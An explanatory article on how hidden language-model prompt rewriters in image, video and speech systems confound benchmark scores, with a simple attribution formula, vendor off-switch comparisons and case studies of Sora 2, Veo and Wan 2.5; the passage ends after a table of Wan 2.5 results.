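# Benchmark validity when image, video and speech systems pass tasks through a hidden language model

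## What is a hidden language-model layer, and which systems have one?

A hidden language-model layer is a language model that processes requests inside a system for making images, video or speech, and that the user does not see or cannot control. In many current image services, for example, a language model processes the user's prompt first. It may lengthen the prompt, make its vague parts specific or reason about it at length. The generator, the component that makes the picture, then works from the language model's text instead of the user's.

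Language models are good at arithmetic and general knowledge. When a generated picture contains the right answer to a question, the image generator may have worked out the answer itself, or the language model may have added it to the prompt beforehand. The picture looks the same either way, so a benchmark that grades the picture measures the whole system and gives little evidence of which part produced the answer.

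### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an image system to "show a teacher writing the answer to 17 times 6", and the system has a prompt rewriter: a language model that turns the user's request into a longer prompt before the generator receives it. (Vendors also speak of a prompt enhancer, upsampler or extension.)

The rewriter receives the ten words along with the developer's standing instructions, which are usually to write a full visual description. In an invented example, it might output: "A woman in a grey cardigan stands at a green chalkboard in a sunlit classroom and writes '17 × 6 = 102' in white chalk, seen from the third row of desks." The user never mentioned 102, but a detailed description of a chalkboard has to specify what is written on it. A current language model can easily multiply 17 by 6, so the product ends up in the prompt. This is called answer supply. The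 language model writes the solution into the prompt, and the generator only has to render it.

Next, a text encoder converts the long prompt into numbers, and the generator turns random noise into a picture that fits those numbers. The board in the picture correctly reads 17 × 6 = 102. An outside observer sees only the original ten-word prompt and the finished picture.

With the rewriter off, the encoder would receive the ten words as typed. The system would then have to draw 102 from "the answer to 17 times 6", without any text that states the number. Researchers test whether systems can do this by switching the rewriter off, or by keeping the rewritten prompt and deleting only the answer from it.

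### What the text encoder and the generator do

A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each. The numbers depend on context, so "bank" gets different values beside "river" than beside "loan". The encoder outputs these lists rather than text, and they guide the generator throughout its work.

In several recent systems, the text encoder is a full language model whose ability to write goes unused. Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, a preprint dated November 26, used the text encoders of four open image editors as chat models, and the encoders answered most of the factual and arithmetic questions correctly. Three of the four can also read images, so they can take in a question printed in the picture. When such a system's prompt rewriter is turned off, no language model writes out the answer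 before the drawing starts, but the encoder is still a language model.

Most stand-alone image and video generators use diffusion or a closely related method, flow matching. During training, the developer blends a captioned picture with random noise and has a neural network estimate the clean picture from the blend and the caption. After many such examples, the network can start from pure noise and produce a picture in small steps.

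Chu and colleagues give the recipe for some flow-matching models that they trained themselves. Write y for the clean picture, ε for the noise and t for a number that runs from 0 to 1. The network sees the blend

x_t = t·y + (1 − t)·ε

and returns an estimate ŷ of the clean picture. To generate, the program begins at t = 0, where x is pure noise. It computes the direction v = (ŷ − x_t)/(1 − t), moves x a short way along it, and repeats with a larger t until t reaches 1. Chu and colleagues used 30 such steps per image for tasks in text and 10 for tasks that mix text with pictures. In their models the network's extra input is another picture, whereas in an ordinary text-to-image system it is the encoder's numbers. Many commercial systems also run the procedure on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end. A video generator runs it on many frames at once.

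This loop produces no intermediate results in words. A generator may still be able to calculate, since every step passes through a large network, and Chu and colleagues trained small generators with no text input to do sums on the canvas. Ordinary training, however, rewards a match between picture and caption, and a caption for a photograph of a chalkboard is likely to give the digits on the board rather than only the problem they solve. A generator therefore probably gets a lot of practice in drawing digits named in the caption and very little in working out which digits to draw.

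### Why developers add the layer

The layer was originally a response to poor image captions. The captions people write for pictures on the web are mostly short and leave out much of what is visible. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), the paper behind the image generator DALL-E 3, describes a remedy. A captioning model wrote long descriptions of the training pictures, and a generator trained on these descriptions followed prompts more closely.

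A generator trained on long descriptions works best with long descriptions, but users type short ones. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4 expand users' prompts into the kind of caption the generator was trained on. In February 2024, the company's first technical report on Sora, its video generator, described both training on long descriptions and expanding prompts for video.

Vendors now give several reasons for rewriting prompts. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, which covers the Imagen image models, says the added detail produces better images and warns that both quality and fidelity to the prompt may suffer without it. For video, Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* says the rewriter can add camera motions, transcription and sound effects. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, which covers the version of DALL-E 3 that Microsoft offered through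 its Azure cloud, also gives safety as a reason. It says the rewriting included guidance meant to reduce requests for public figures, trademarked characters and violent or sexual content.

None of these three documents lists solving problems among the purposes, but a rewriter that adds detail also adds knowledge. In Microsoft's example, the rewriter expands "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" into a prompt that mentions the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. The generator still has to depict the Space Needle correctly, but the rewriter has supplied the fact that it is in Seattle. A test of world knowledge that graded only the picture would credit the generator with that fact.

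Some researchers add a rewriter for its reasoning. Chu and colleagues call this a common remedy for generators that do badly on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

### Four arrangements

Systems differ in where the language model is placed and in whether people outside the company can read its output. Most of the relevant systems use one of four arrangements.

#### A separate prompt rewriter

In the chalkboard example, the hidden language model expanded the user's prompt and passed the longer text to the generator. Google's Imagen and Veo 2 work this way, as does Alibaba's Qwen-Image. In an example from Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Image API reference*, a 13-word request for a joyful orange cat becomes a prompt of about 140 words that adds a living room, a half-open window and a garden outside.

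In image editing, the rewriter may read the input picture as well as the instruction, as it did in the tests by Chu and colleagues. It can then answer a question that appears only in the picture. Rewriting is also partly random, so two images from the same request may come from different prompts. Google Cloud shows a sample response to a request for two images of a raccoon in formal clothes, in which one rewritten prompt describes a tuxedo and the other a black-jacketed suit.

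This arrangement is in principle the easiest to study, because ordinary text passes between the two models. An evaluator with full access can read, edit or bypass that text.

#### A chat model that calls an image tool

In some systems, the user talks to a general-purpose assistant, which decides when to create an image and writes the prompt for it. OpenAI describes such a tool in its developer documentation and states that the chat model automatically revises the prompt. A sample request asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves unclear who is wearing the scarf. In the sample revised prompt, the otter is wearing it. The chat model made that choice, but a viewer might attribute it to the image generator.

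The assistant can draw on the conversation and any images in it, and it can be a very strong model. OpenAI's sample code, for example, uses GPT-6 Astra. A system can also have more than one layer. In Alibaba Cloud's sample code for developers, a chat model, qwen-plus, calls Qwen-Image as a tool. The code leaves Qwen-Image's own rewriting on, which is the default, so the user's request passes through two language models before it reaches the generator.

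#### A unified multimodal model with a thinking mode

A unified multimodal model both understands inputs and generates images, using either one network or a set of tightly joined networks. Chu and colleagues tested four of these models: BAGEL, Emu3.5, InternVL-U and SenseNova. Unified models often have a thinking mode, in which a text module writes out reasoning before the generation module draws the image.

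In this case there is no separate rewriter to remove, and the model may use the same weights to reason and to draw. But the reasoning is still text, so researchers who run the model themselves can read it. They can also compare results with thinking mode on and off. Whether the reasoning influences the image depends on the design. Chu and colleagues report that in Emu3.5's thinking mode, the generation module does not receive the answer that the text module has written.

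Google's Gemini image models, called Nano Banana, seem to belong in this group because Google's *Nano Banana image generation* describes image generation as a native Gemini capability.

#### A speech pipeline

In a speech pipeline, a recogniser turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. If someone asks for 17 times 6, the language model writes "one hundred and two" before the synthesiser makes any sound, so few people would credit the synthesiser with the multiplication. An image system can divide the work in the same way, but the division is much less obvious.

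The developer of a speech pipeline can log both the transcript and the reply, but users of a finished voice product see only what the vendor chooses to display. Other voice systems merge the three steps into a single model that takes in and produces sound, which makes it about as hard to tell where an answer arose as in a unified image model. Chu and colleagues' experiments cover images and video but not speech.

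### What vendors disclose and what users can turn off

To separate the language model from the generator, an evaluator needs a way to turn the language model off, or at least a copy of the text that the generator received. The table shows which of these each system offered in 2026, according to the vendors' documentation. OpenAI's documentation of its tool dates from late in the year, since it records the shutdown of an older image model on October 23. Alibaba Cloud's lists a model version dated June 22, and the documentation from Google and Google Cloud is undated.

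| System | Language-model step | Off switch | Does the user get the text? | Vendor documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image generation tool | Chat model revises the prompt | None among the listed options | Yes, in the field `revised_prompt` | OpenAI |
| DALL-E 3 on Azure (retired March 4, 2026) | Prompt rewriter | None | Yes, in the field `revised_prompt` | Microsoft |
| Imagen 3 and 4 on Google Cloud | Prompt rewriter, on by default | `enhancePrompt` set to false | Only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words | Google Cloud |
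| Veo 2 on Google Cloud | Prompt rewriter, on by default | `enhancePrompt` set to false | Only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words | Google Cloud |
| Qwen-Image 2.0 | Prompt rewriter, on by default | `prompt_extend` set to false | Not among the listed response fields | Alibaba Cloud |
| Gemini image models | Thinking, on by default | None among the listed levels; the lowest is "minimal" | Google implies that users can view the process | Google |

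A service may show users the rewritten prompt without letting them turn rewriting off, or the reverse. Microsoft stated that customers could neither disable nor customise the rewriting for DALL-E 3, but it returned every rewritten prompt. An evaluator could therefore check whether rewriting had added an answer to the prompt, but could not find out what the generator would have done with the user's own words. Alibaba Cloud lets any user turn rewriting off, but its listed response fields contain only a link to the image, its dimensions and some bookkeeping data, not the rewritten prompt.

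Google Cloud's 30-word limit hides the rewritten prompt in many of the cases where an evaluator would want to check it for an answer. The ten-word request about 17 times 6 would come back with its rewritten prompt, but word problems and science questions often run past 30 words. The Imagen switch may also matter mostly for already published results, because Google's Gemini API documentation now describes Imagen as a legacy line that Google has shut down. Google Cloud's instructions for the switch do not mention the shutdown.

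Google Cloud's instructions for turning off Veo's rewriter name only one model, veo-2.0-generate-001. They mention Veo 3 and Veo 3.1 in connection with video resolution, but do not state whether users can turn the rewriter off in those versions. This is a serious gap because researchers have tested Veo 3 for reasoning. According to the description of the setting, the rewriter is Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, which could solve a school problem while writing the scene description.

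OpenAI's case is less clear than its table row suggests. OpenAI's guide *Image generation* describes two ways to use its image models: the Responses API, where a chat model calls the image tool, and the Image API, where the developer names the image model directly and the request includes no chat model. A language model could still run inside the service, so without further evidence we can't assume that using the Image API avoids one. Chu and colleagues count GPT-Image-2.5 among the systems whose language model always runs.

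Alibaba's switch is the most useful of these switches for research. The parameter `prompt_extend` also controls rewriting in the company's Wan image and video models, and Chu and colleagues used it to run the same items with rewriting on and off. Alibaba appears to be keeping it. A guide to the newer Qwen-Image 3.0 from Runware, a hosting company, describes prompt extension as on by default and lists an added setting for the rewriting strategy.

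The Gemini image models give users the least control over the language-model step. Developers can set the thinking level on some of them. Nano Banana 2.1 has three levels and defaults to "medium", while Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and its Lite version have two and default to "minimal". Google says thinking "always happens by default", whether or not the user views it. According to APIYI, a second-hand source, Google states in its documentation that users of the Gemini 3 image models cannot disable thinking. Evaluators of these models have to rely on indirect evidence about which component produced an answer.

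Even what the thinking consists of is somewhat uncertain. Chu and colleagues, citing Google, write that Gemini image models always think in text before drawing. APIYI, also citing Google, writes that the model makes interim images to test composition and logic, the last of which is the finished picture. The two accounts are compatible, but if the second is right, some of the work before the final image is done in pictures, and an evaluator should not attribute all of it to the language model.

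## What does a benchmark score measure when a language model may have supplied the answer?

Suppose an image system takes a test of 1,000 problems like 17 times 6 and draws the right answer to 722 of them, scoring 72.2%. Anyone can check that score by looking at the pictures, but it doesn't show what each part of the system can do.

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity to deal with a similar problem, testing traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity for AI benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the ability under test. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the test, so a score of 72.2% can support one claim well and another poorly.

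Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and described each by its phenomenon, its task, its metric and the claims its authors made. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. If an image benchmark used the same problems but asked for a drawn answer, its score would be weaker evidence of mathematical reasoning, because an image generator can draw the right digits without doing any mathematics.

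The review recommends measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", with separate baselines for other skills the task demands. Only 53.4% of the reviewed articles offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. The review's advice also applies to video and speech systems, but its percentages don't, because it left out benchmarks that need audio or video.

Better scoring does not solve the problem. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluators of deployed AI systems can measure something consistently and report it accurately without identifying the capability they want to compare. For example, a judge that reads every drawn digit correctly still can't determine whether the image model or a hidden language model did the sum.

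Benchmarks can also measure something other than what their names suggest. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The rankings from BBQ-accuracy, a social bias benchmark, were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. A picture benchmark might similarly rank image systems by the strength of their language models. Researchers could look for this by comparing its rankings with those from text-only tests. A match would be weak evidence, because Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlate as strongly as benchmarks of the same capability. A match could also arise because companies with strong language models also build strong image generators.

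### Three claims from one score

People may use a score like 72.2% to support any of these claims:

- **The product claim:** the product solves the task.
- **The generator claim:** the generator solves the task.
- **The class claim:** generators as a class are learning to reason.

A benchmark score can still support claims about a product as a whole when a hidden language model supplies the answers. If a customer asks an image generator for a picture showing the answer to 17 times 6, the picture should contain 102, whichever part of the system does the multiplication. The score estimates how often the product gets such requests right, provided the evaluator used the same settings as the customer.

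The generator claim does depend on which part multiplied, and the score alone can't settle that.

The class claim needs even more support, because it requires the generator claim to hold for several systems and usually relies on improvement over time. Language models have improved over the same years as generators, and a vendor can put a newer language model in front of an old generator. Scores could then rise across the industry without any generator having learned to reason. Claims of general reasoning are already hard to justify in text-only testing, where Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, object that they often rest on narrow benchmarks such as graduate-level exam questions.

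In the influential paper *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 through a service that includes a prompt rewriter. They treated the rewriter and the generator as a "single black-box entity", and acknowledged that for some tasks, such as Sudoku, the solution probably came from the language model. These results support a claim about Veo as a product, but the paper's title and main conclusion are about video models as a class.

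To check whether a language model could have supplied the answers, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the input images for robot navigation, mazes and visual symmetry. It could not reliably solve these three tasks, which makes it more plausible that the generator solved them itself. But the paper covers 62 tasks in its qualitative part alone, and for most of them it reports only the black-box result.

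### How the two models share a score

A simple formula shows how much each part can contribute:

system accuracy = P(language model solves) × P(generator renders a supplied answer) + P(language model fails) × P(generator solves alone)

P stands for probability, or the share of tasks on which something happens. With one letter for each quantity, the formula becomes

S = L·r + (1 − L)·g

where

- S is the system's accuracy, the share of all tasks with a correct answer in the picture;
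- L is the share of tasks for which the language model finds the right answer and puts it into the prompt;
- 1 − L is the share for which it doesn't;
- r is the generator's success rate at drawing the answer when the prompt contains it;
- g is the generator's success rate at producing the answer when the prompt does not contain it.

In an invented example, the language model solves 90% of the tasks, the generator correctly draws 80% of the answers it receives, and the generator alone solves 2% of the tasks that the language model fails. The system's accuracy is 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.722, or 72.2%. Only 0.2 of those 72.2 points come from tasks that the generator had to solve itself. If the same generator is paired with a weaker language model that solves 60% of the tasks, accuracy is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.488, or 48.8%, which is 23.4 points lower.

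The table adds some other invented cases.

| Invented case | L | r | g | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 72.2% |
| Weaker language model | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 48.8% |
| Generator that solves ten times as many tasks alone | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 74.0% |
| Weaker language model, better renderer | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 57.8% |
| Weak renderer | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 27.2% |

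In the third row, a tenfold improvement in the generator's own problem-solving adds only 1.8 points, because it helps only on the tasks that the language model fails. In the formula, raising g by one point raises the score by 1 − L points, which is a tenth of a point here. Raising L by one point raises the score by r − g, or 0.78 points. When the language model solves nearly every task, the score barely depends on whether the generator can reason.

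Nobody can calculate the three unknown parts from the score alone, because it is only one number. A generator that solved 72.2% of the tasks without help would get the same score as the system in the first row.

#### What the formula assumes

The formula is exact if an evaluator can sort the tasks of a single run by whether the prompt contained the right answer, because it then just adds up the successes in each group. Chu and colleagues provide these counts for the unified model SenseNova in thinking mode. It produced 287 correct pictures on the 290 items whose written reasoning contained the answer and 1 on the other 10, for a total of 288 out of 300, or 96.0%. The arithmetic guarantees that this total matches the measured score, so the match is not new evidence about SenseNova.

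An evaluator who multiplies the rates from separate tests assumes that success at solving a problem is independent of success at drawing its answer. But a problem with a long answer may be harder both to solve and to draw. The answers that the language model gets right would then be easier than average to draw, and a drawing rate measured on all the answers would be too low for them.

The formula also doesn't account for how a language model's mistake can affect the generator. A language model that gets a sum wrong will often put the wrong number in the prompt, and the generator may draw that number even if it could have found the right one itself. In that case g, measured inside the system, understates what the generator could do with the user's original prompt.

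The first term may also hide some of the generator's problem-solving ability. When the prompt contains the answer, the formula counts a correct picture as rendering, even if the generator could have solved the problem without help. The formula also leaves out partial help and grading errors, although real rewrites can include half of the working and judges sometimes misread a picture.

### Answer supply and rephrasing

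A rewriter may improve a score without solving anything. To find out how much of its effect comes from supplying answers, an evaluator needs three scores for the same tasks and the same generator: F with the full rewritten prompt, D with the rewritten prompt after deletion of the answer, and N with no rewriting. The total effect then splits into two parts:

F − N = (F − D) + (D − N)

The difference F − D measures the gain from supplying the answer, and D − N measures the gain from rephrasing the task. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system scores 70% with the full rewrite, 25% with the answer deleted and 15% with no rewrite. The rewriter adds 55 points, 45 from supplying the answer and 10 from rephrasing. In the tests by Chu and colleagues, almost all of the rewriter's effect came from supplying the answer.

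Rephrasing can matter because a generator responds to a request's wording as well as its content. Without solving the problem, a rewriter can make a correct picture more likely by turning a short question into the kind of long description that many generators were trained on, specifying where the writing should go, and adding an instruction to leave everything else unchanged.

Wiedemer and colleagues found that wording strongly affected how well Veo 3 completed a pattern symmetrically. The success rate on the first attempt differed by 40 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for recognisable shapes, and by 64 points for random patterns. When they asked Veo 3 to mark out the objects in a photograph, it did better with a green background than a white one, possibly because green screens are common in video. Veo's own rewriter also processed these prompts, so some of the effect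 may have come through it.

Rephrasing can also make results worse. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five open image models on increasingly long prose descriptions, with all prompt enhancers off. For every model, a vision-language model acting as judge preferred the pictures made from the shortest descriptions to those made from the longest. FLUX.1 Dev cuts off prompts after 512 tokens, but that can't explain the results for the other four. Longer prompts did help when they used a structured format whose extra fields added new information about the picture, such as the positions of objects. D − N could therefore quite possibly be negative, which would partly cancel the benefit of answer supply in the total.

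One weakness of the split is that it depends on the order of the steps. In the invented example, the evaluator could instead add only the answer to the user's original prompt. If the system then scores 40%, the answer seems to be worth 25 points and the rephrasing 30, rather than 45 and 10. The two methods disagree when the answer raises the score more with the rephrasing than without it, for example if the generator reliably writes 102 only when the prompt also says where to write it.

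It can also be unclear what counts as the answer. The Space Needle in Microsoft's Seattle example would be a detail in a test of picture composition but could be the answer in a test of world knowledge. An editor may miss some forms of the answer. If the editor removes "102" but leaves "100 plus 2" in the prompt, the effect of supplying the answer will be counted as an effect of rephrasing.

### How people misread the scores

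A vendor could replace the language model in its image service without changing the generator. In the invented figures, L would then rise from 0.60 to 0.90 and the score from 48.8% to 72.2%. Readers who saw that gain of more than 23 points on a chart of the service's scores would probably take it as progress in image generation.

Chen and colleagues kept one image generator fixed and varied the language model that wrote its prompts from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters. The score on GenEval++, which tests how well pictures match requests, rose from 46.4% to 86.8%.

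Wiedemer and colleagues interpret the improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 as a rapid advance in video models' capabilities. On 5×5 mazes, the share solved within ten attempts rose from 14% to 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on mazes, which makes it less likely that a language model was responsible for that improvement. For tasks without such a check, a reader would have to know whether Google had changed the rewriter between versions before attributing an improvement to the video model.

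Comparisons between companies can go wrong in the same way. Say one company pairs an excellent renderer (r = 0.95) with a mediocre language model (L = 0.60), and its system scores 57.8%. A rival with a worse renderer (0.80) and a better language model (0.90) scores 72.2%. A leaderboard would put the rival first, and a developer who wanted a generator to use with their own language model might choose the rival's, even though the first company's generator would score 85.7% with a language model that solves 90% of the tasks.

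Giving both systems the same test does not ensure a valid comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which is about attempts to make AI systems misbehave, argues that using the same measurement procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. Here, the evaluator sends both systems the same request, but their generators receive different prompts.

A weak renderer causes the opposite mistake by hiding correct solutions. In the last row of the table, the language model solves 90% of the tasks, but the system scores only 27.2%. Anyone who sees only the pictures might conclude that the system can't solve the problems. Chu and colleagues found a real case in the unified model InternVL-U, which wrote the right answer in its reasoning for 148 of 300 items but drew it correctly for only 36 of them. In the invented system, raising r from 0.30 to 0.80 would add 45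 points, which could look like a breakthrough in reasoning even though only the drawing had improved.

### The case for scoring whole systems

Many people who consult benchmarks only need to know how well the whole product performs. A publisher that wants correct diagrams for a textbook has no reason to penalise a service for using a language model, just as it wouldn't penalise an illustrator for looking something up. Someone assessing what a service could help its users do also needs to consider the whole product. A score for the generator alone would measure a configuration that customers may never use.

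Removing the language model may also be unfair to the generator. Chen and colleagues trained their generator partly on structured descriptions and trained a language model to write them. They describe the system's quality as the product of how well the description format conveys information to the generator and how well the language model fills in the format. The equation is schematic, and they did not fit it to data, but it reasonably suggests that when a company designs two parts to work together, a low score for one part on unfamiliar input partly reflects the input.

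OpenAI makes a related argument about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a language model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI uses both settings in its products and recommends that evaluators use them too. The company has an obvious interest in higher scores, but the official harness was not neutral either, because it discarded the model's reasoning after every move. A test without a prompt rewriter also reflects a choice about what to leave out.

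ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, now publishes both kinds of result. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the model's best score as 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the other to test how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. This is only partly comparable to the case of image systems, because both ARC scores come from the same language model and the second harness preserves that model's own work, whereas a prompt rewriter can supply an answer that the image generator did not work out.

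The two scores were still easy to confuse. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison without a caveat. ARC Prize has said it will label every score on its leaderboard with the harness used. Chen and colleagues similarly list image systems' results with and without prompt enhancement in separate groups.

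## Did Sora 2 answer science and mathematics questions itself?

The confusion between system and generator became widely known with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora 2 answers science questions directly in its generated videos*, the research organisation Epoch AI gave Sora 2 ten random questions from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. For each question, Epoch AI asked for a video of a professor holding up the answer's letter on a sheet of paper. Sora 2 scored 55%, compared with 72% for the language model GPT-5.

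Epoch AI pointed out that a language model could have rewritten the prompt to include the answer before Sora 2 made the video. The Decoder noted that HunyuanVideo, another video system, rewrites prompts in a similar way, but that nobody had confirmed whether Sora does.

As with the number on the chalkboard, a rewriter that filled in the scene would have to specify the letter on the paper. One advantage of the design was that a single large letter is easy to draw, so Sora 2 probably lost few points to bad drawing. Its score should therefore be close to the share of questions that some part of the system got right.

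### How much ten questions can show

A score of 55% on ten questions means 5.5 right answers, so Epoch AI presumably made several videos per question and averaged the results. The Decoder does not say how many. Ten videos per question could produce exactly 55% and 72%, but smaller numbers could also fit if the scores were rounded.

Generating more videos per question reduces the error from random variation between videos, but not the error from testing only ten questions. In the worst case, Sora 2 always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, so extra videos add no information. The standard error is then √(0.55 × 0.45 / 10) = 0.157, or about 16 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals, by Wilson's method for small samples, run from about 27% to 80% for Sora 2 and from about 41% to 90% for GPT-5. The lower end for Sora 2 is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among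 four options. The intervals would be narrower if results on the same question varied from video to video, but ten questions would still be too few for a reliable comparison with GPT-5.

Epoch AI is usually more thorough with GPQA Diamond. It runs the test on language models under standardised conditions to check the scores that developers report.

A larger experiment showed that Sora 2's score was not due to chance. *Thinking with Video* (Tong, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tested Sora 2 on 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and 57.6% of its spoken answers were right (95% interval about 51% to 64%). GPT-5 scored 85.7%. Sora 2 as a product could therefore answer more than half of these questions, but this result does not show whether the video generator contributed to the answers.

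### The text questions in VideoThinkBench

The GPQA questions were part of VideoThinkBench, a benchmark that Tong and colleagues built to find out whether video models can reason. It has 4,149 items: 1,453 text questions from 13 existing tests and 2,696 visual puzzles. The team revised the paper in April 2026 and changed some of the numbers, so older summaries may give different scores.

For each text question, Sora 2 received the problem twice, once in the prompt and once in an image. For most of the mathematics problems and for GPQA, the prompt specified a ten-second video in which the solution appears step by step on a whiteboard and a voice gives only the final answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then graded the last frame of the video and a transcript of the speech separately. Tong and colleagues checked 173 of these grades by hand and found that GPT-4o had graded 89.6% of the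 frames and 97.7% of the transcripts correctly.

| Test | Content | Questions | Sora 2, spoken (%) | Sora 2, last frame (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 185 | 98.9 | 75.7 | 100.0 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92.0 | 67.0 | 99.0 |
| AIME 2024 | Harder competition mathematics | 30 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 95.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Harder competition mathematics | 30 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 94.6 |
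| BBH | Mixed reasoning | 130 | 80.6 | 69.8 | 94.6 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 57 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 86.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder general knowledge | 70 | 76.5 | 72.0 | 91.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 198 | 57.6 | 51.5 | 85.7 |
| SuperGPQA (easy part) | Graduate-level, many fields | 284 | 44.5 | 53.2 | 68.3 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with pictures | 40 | 75.7 | 67.6 | 67.5 |
| MathVision | Mathematics with pictures | 109 | 46.7 | 44.9 | 71.6 |
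| MMBench | Questions about pictures | 120 | 89.0 | 60.4 | 84.2 |
| MMMU | College subjects with pictures | 100 | 69.2 | 38.3 | 77.0 |

Sora 2's spoken answers to GSM8K questions were 98.9% accurate, the same score as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sora 2 trailed the language models by much more on AIME and GPQA.

On most of the tests, Sora 2 spoke the right answer more often than it wrote it. The gap on GSM8K is 23 points, too large for grading errors to explain easily. Tong and colleagues attribute the gap to Sora 2's trouble generating accurate written text. If they are right, the system often had the correct answer but failed to write it correctly.

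Tong and colleagues ran three tests to find out where these answers came from.

### New numbers in old problems

Sora 2 might have seen the test questions during training and memorised the answers. To check this, Tong and colleagues had two language models write new versions of the GSM8K and MATH-500 problems. Each new problem kept the structure of the original solution but had different numbers and sometimes a different story.

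Sora 2 did about as well on the new problems. Its spoken accuracy went from 98.9% to 100.0% on GSM8K and from 92.0% to 91.0% on MATH-500. Its last-frame scores rose from 75.7% to 78.4% on GSM8K and from 67.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500, although the MATH-500 rise could be due to chance because each set had only about 100 problems.

This is good evidence against memorised answers, since a system that had only memorised the answer 18 would fail when the answer became 24. Sora 2 may still have learned the general method from similar problems.

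Tong and colleagues conclude that the performance comes from Sora 2's "inherent ability". That holds for the system as a whole, but the test can't show whether the video generator solved the problems or a language model solved them while rewriting the prompt. A language model that solves the old problems would also solve the new ones and put the new answers into the prompt, so the results would look the same either way.

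### Right answers with wrong working

The second test compared the final answer with the working on the whiteboard. Tong and colleagues judged the written solutions by hand in 115 cases where Sora 2 had both written and spoken the right answer. The supplement to the conference version, *Thinking with Video* (2026), gives the full breakdown in percentages, from which the number of cases in each category can be calculated.

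| Written working | Share | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Completely correct | 13.91% | 16 |
| Correct logic with writing errors | 29.57% | 34 |
| Unreadable or incorrect logic | 43.48% | 50 |
| Missing | 6.96% | 8 |
| Not needed for this question | 6.09% | 7 |

In 58 of the 115 cases, the right answer appeared with working that was unreadable, wrong or missing. Someone solving a problem usually needs the earlier steps to reach the last one, so a mistake in the middle tends to spoil the result. A right answer without correct, readable working may well have come from somewhere else.

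The mismatch has other explanations, however. A large network can compute an answer internally without using the steps it draws. In that case, the generator would still have solved the problem, but the whiteboard would not show how. Some of the questions are also multiple choice, so a system can guess the right letter.

The figure of 13.91% also makes the working look worse than it was, because it leaves out another 34 cases in which the logic was correct and only the writing was faulty. Including them gives 50 cases with sound logic, the same number as in the group with unreadable or incorrect logic. The published breakdown does not separate unreadable logic from incorrect logic. Incorrect logic beside a correct answer suggests that the answer did not come from the working. Unreadable logic may only mean that the generator is bad at drawing long lines of text, which could happen whether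 the generator or a language model had worked out the steps.

Tong and colleagues also sampled only correct answers, and a comparison with wrong answers would help. If the working were garbled just as often when Sora 2 got the answer wrong, the working would seem to have little to do with the answer. If good working mostly came with right answers, the two would be connected, but a rewriter that supplied both could also produce that connection.

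### Wan 2.5 with its rewriter off and on

Tong and colleagues could not control any rewriter inside Sora 2, so they ran the most direct test on Wan 2.5, Alibaba's video model, which has a switch for rewriting. They tested it on parts of GSM8K, MMLU and MMMU with the rewriter off and on.

| Test | Last frame, off (%) | Last frame, on (%) | Spoken, off (%) | Spoken, on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 78.4 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
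| MMLU | 0.0 | 74.1 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| MMMU | 2.0 | 47.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 |

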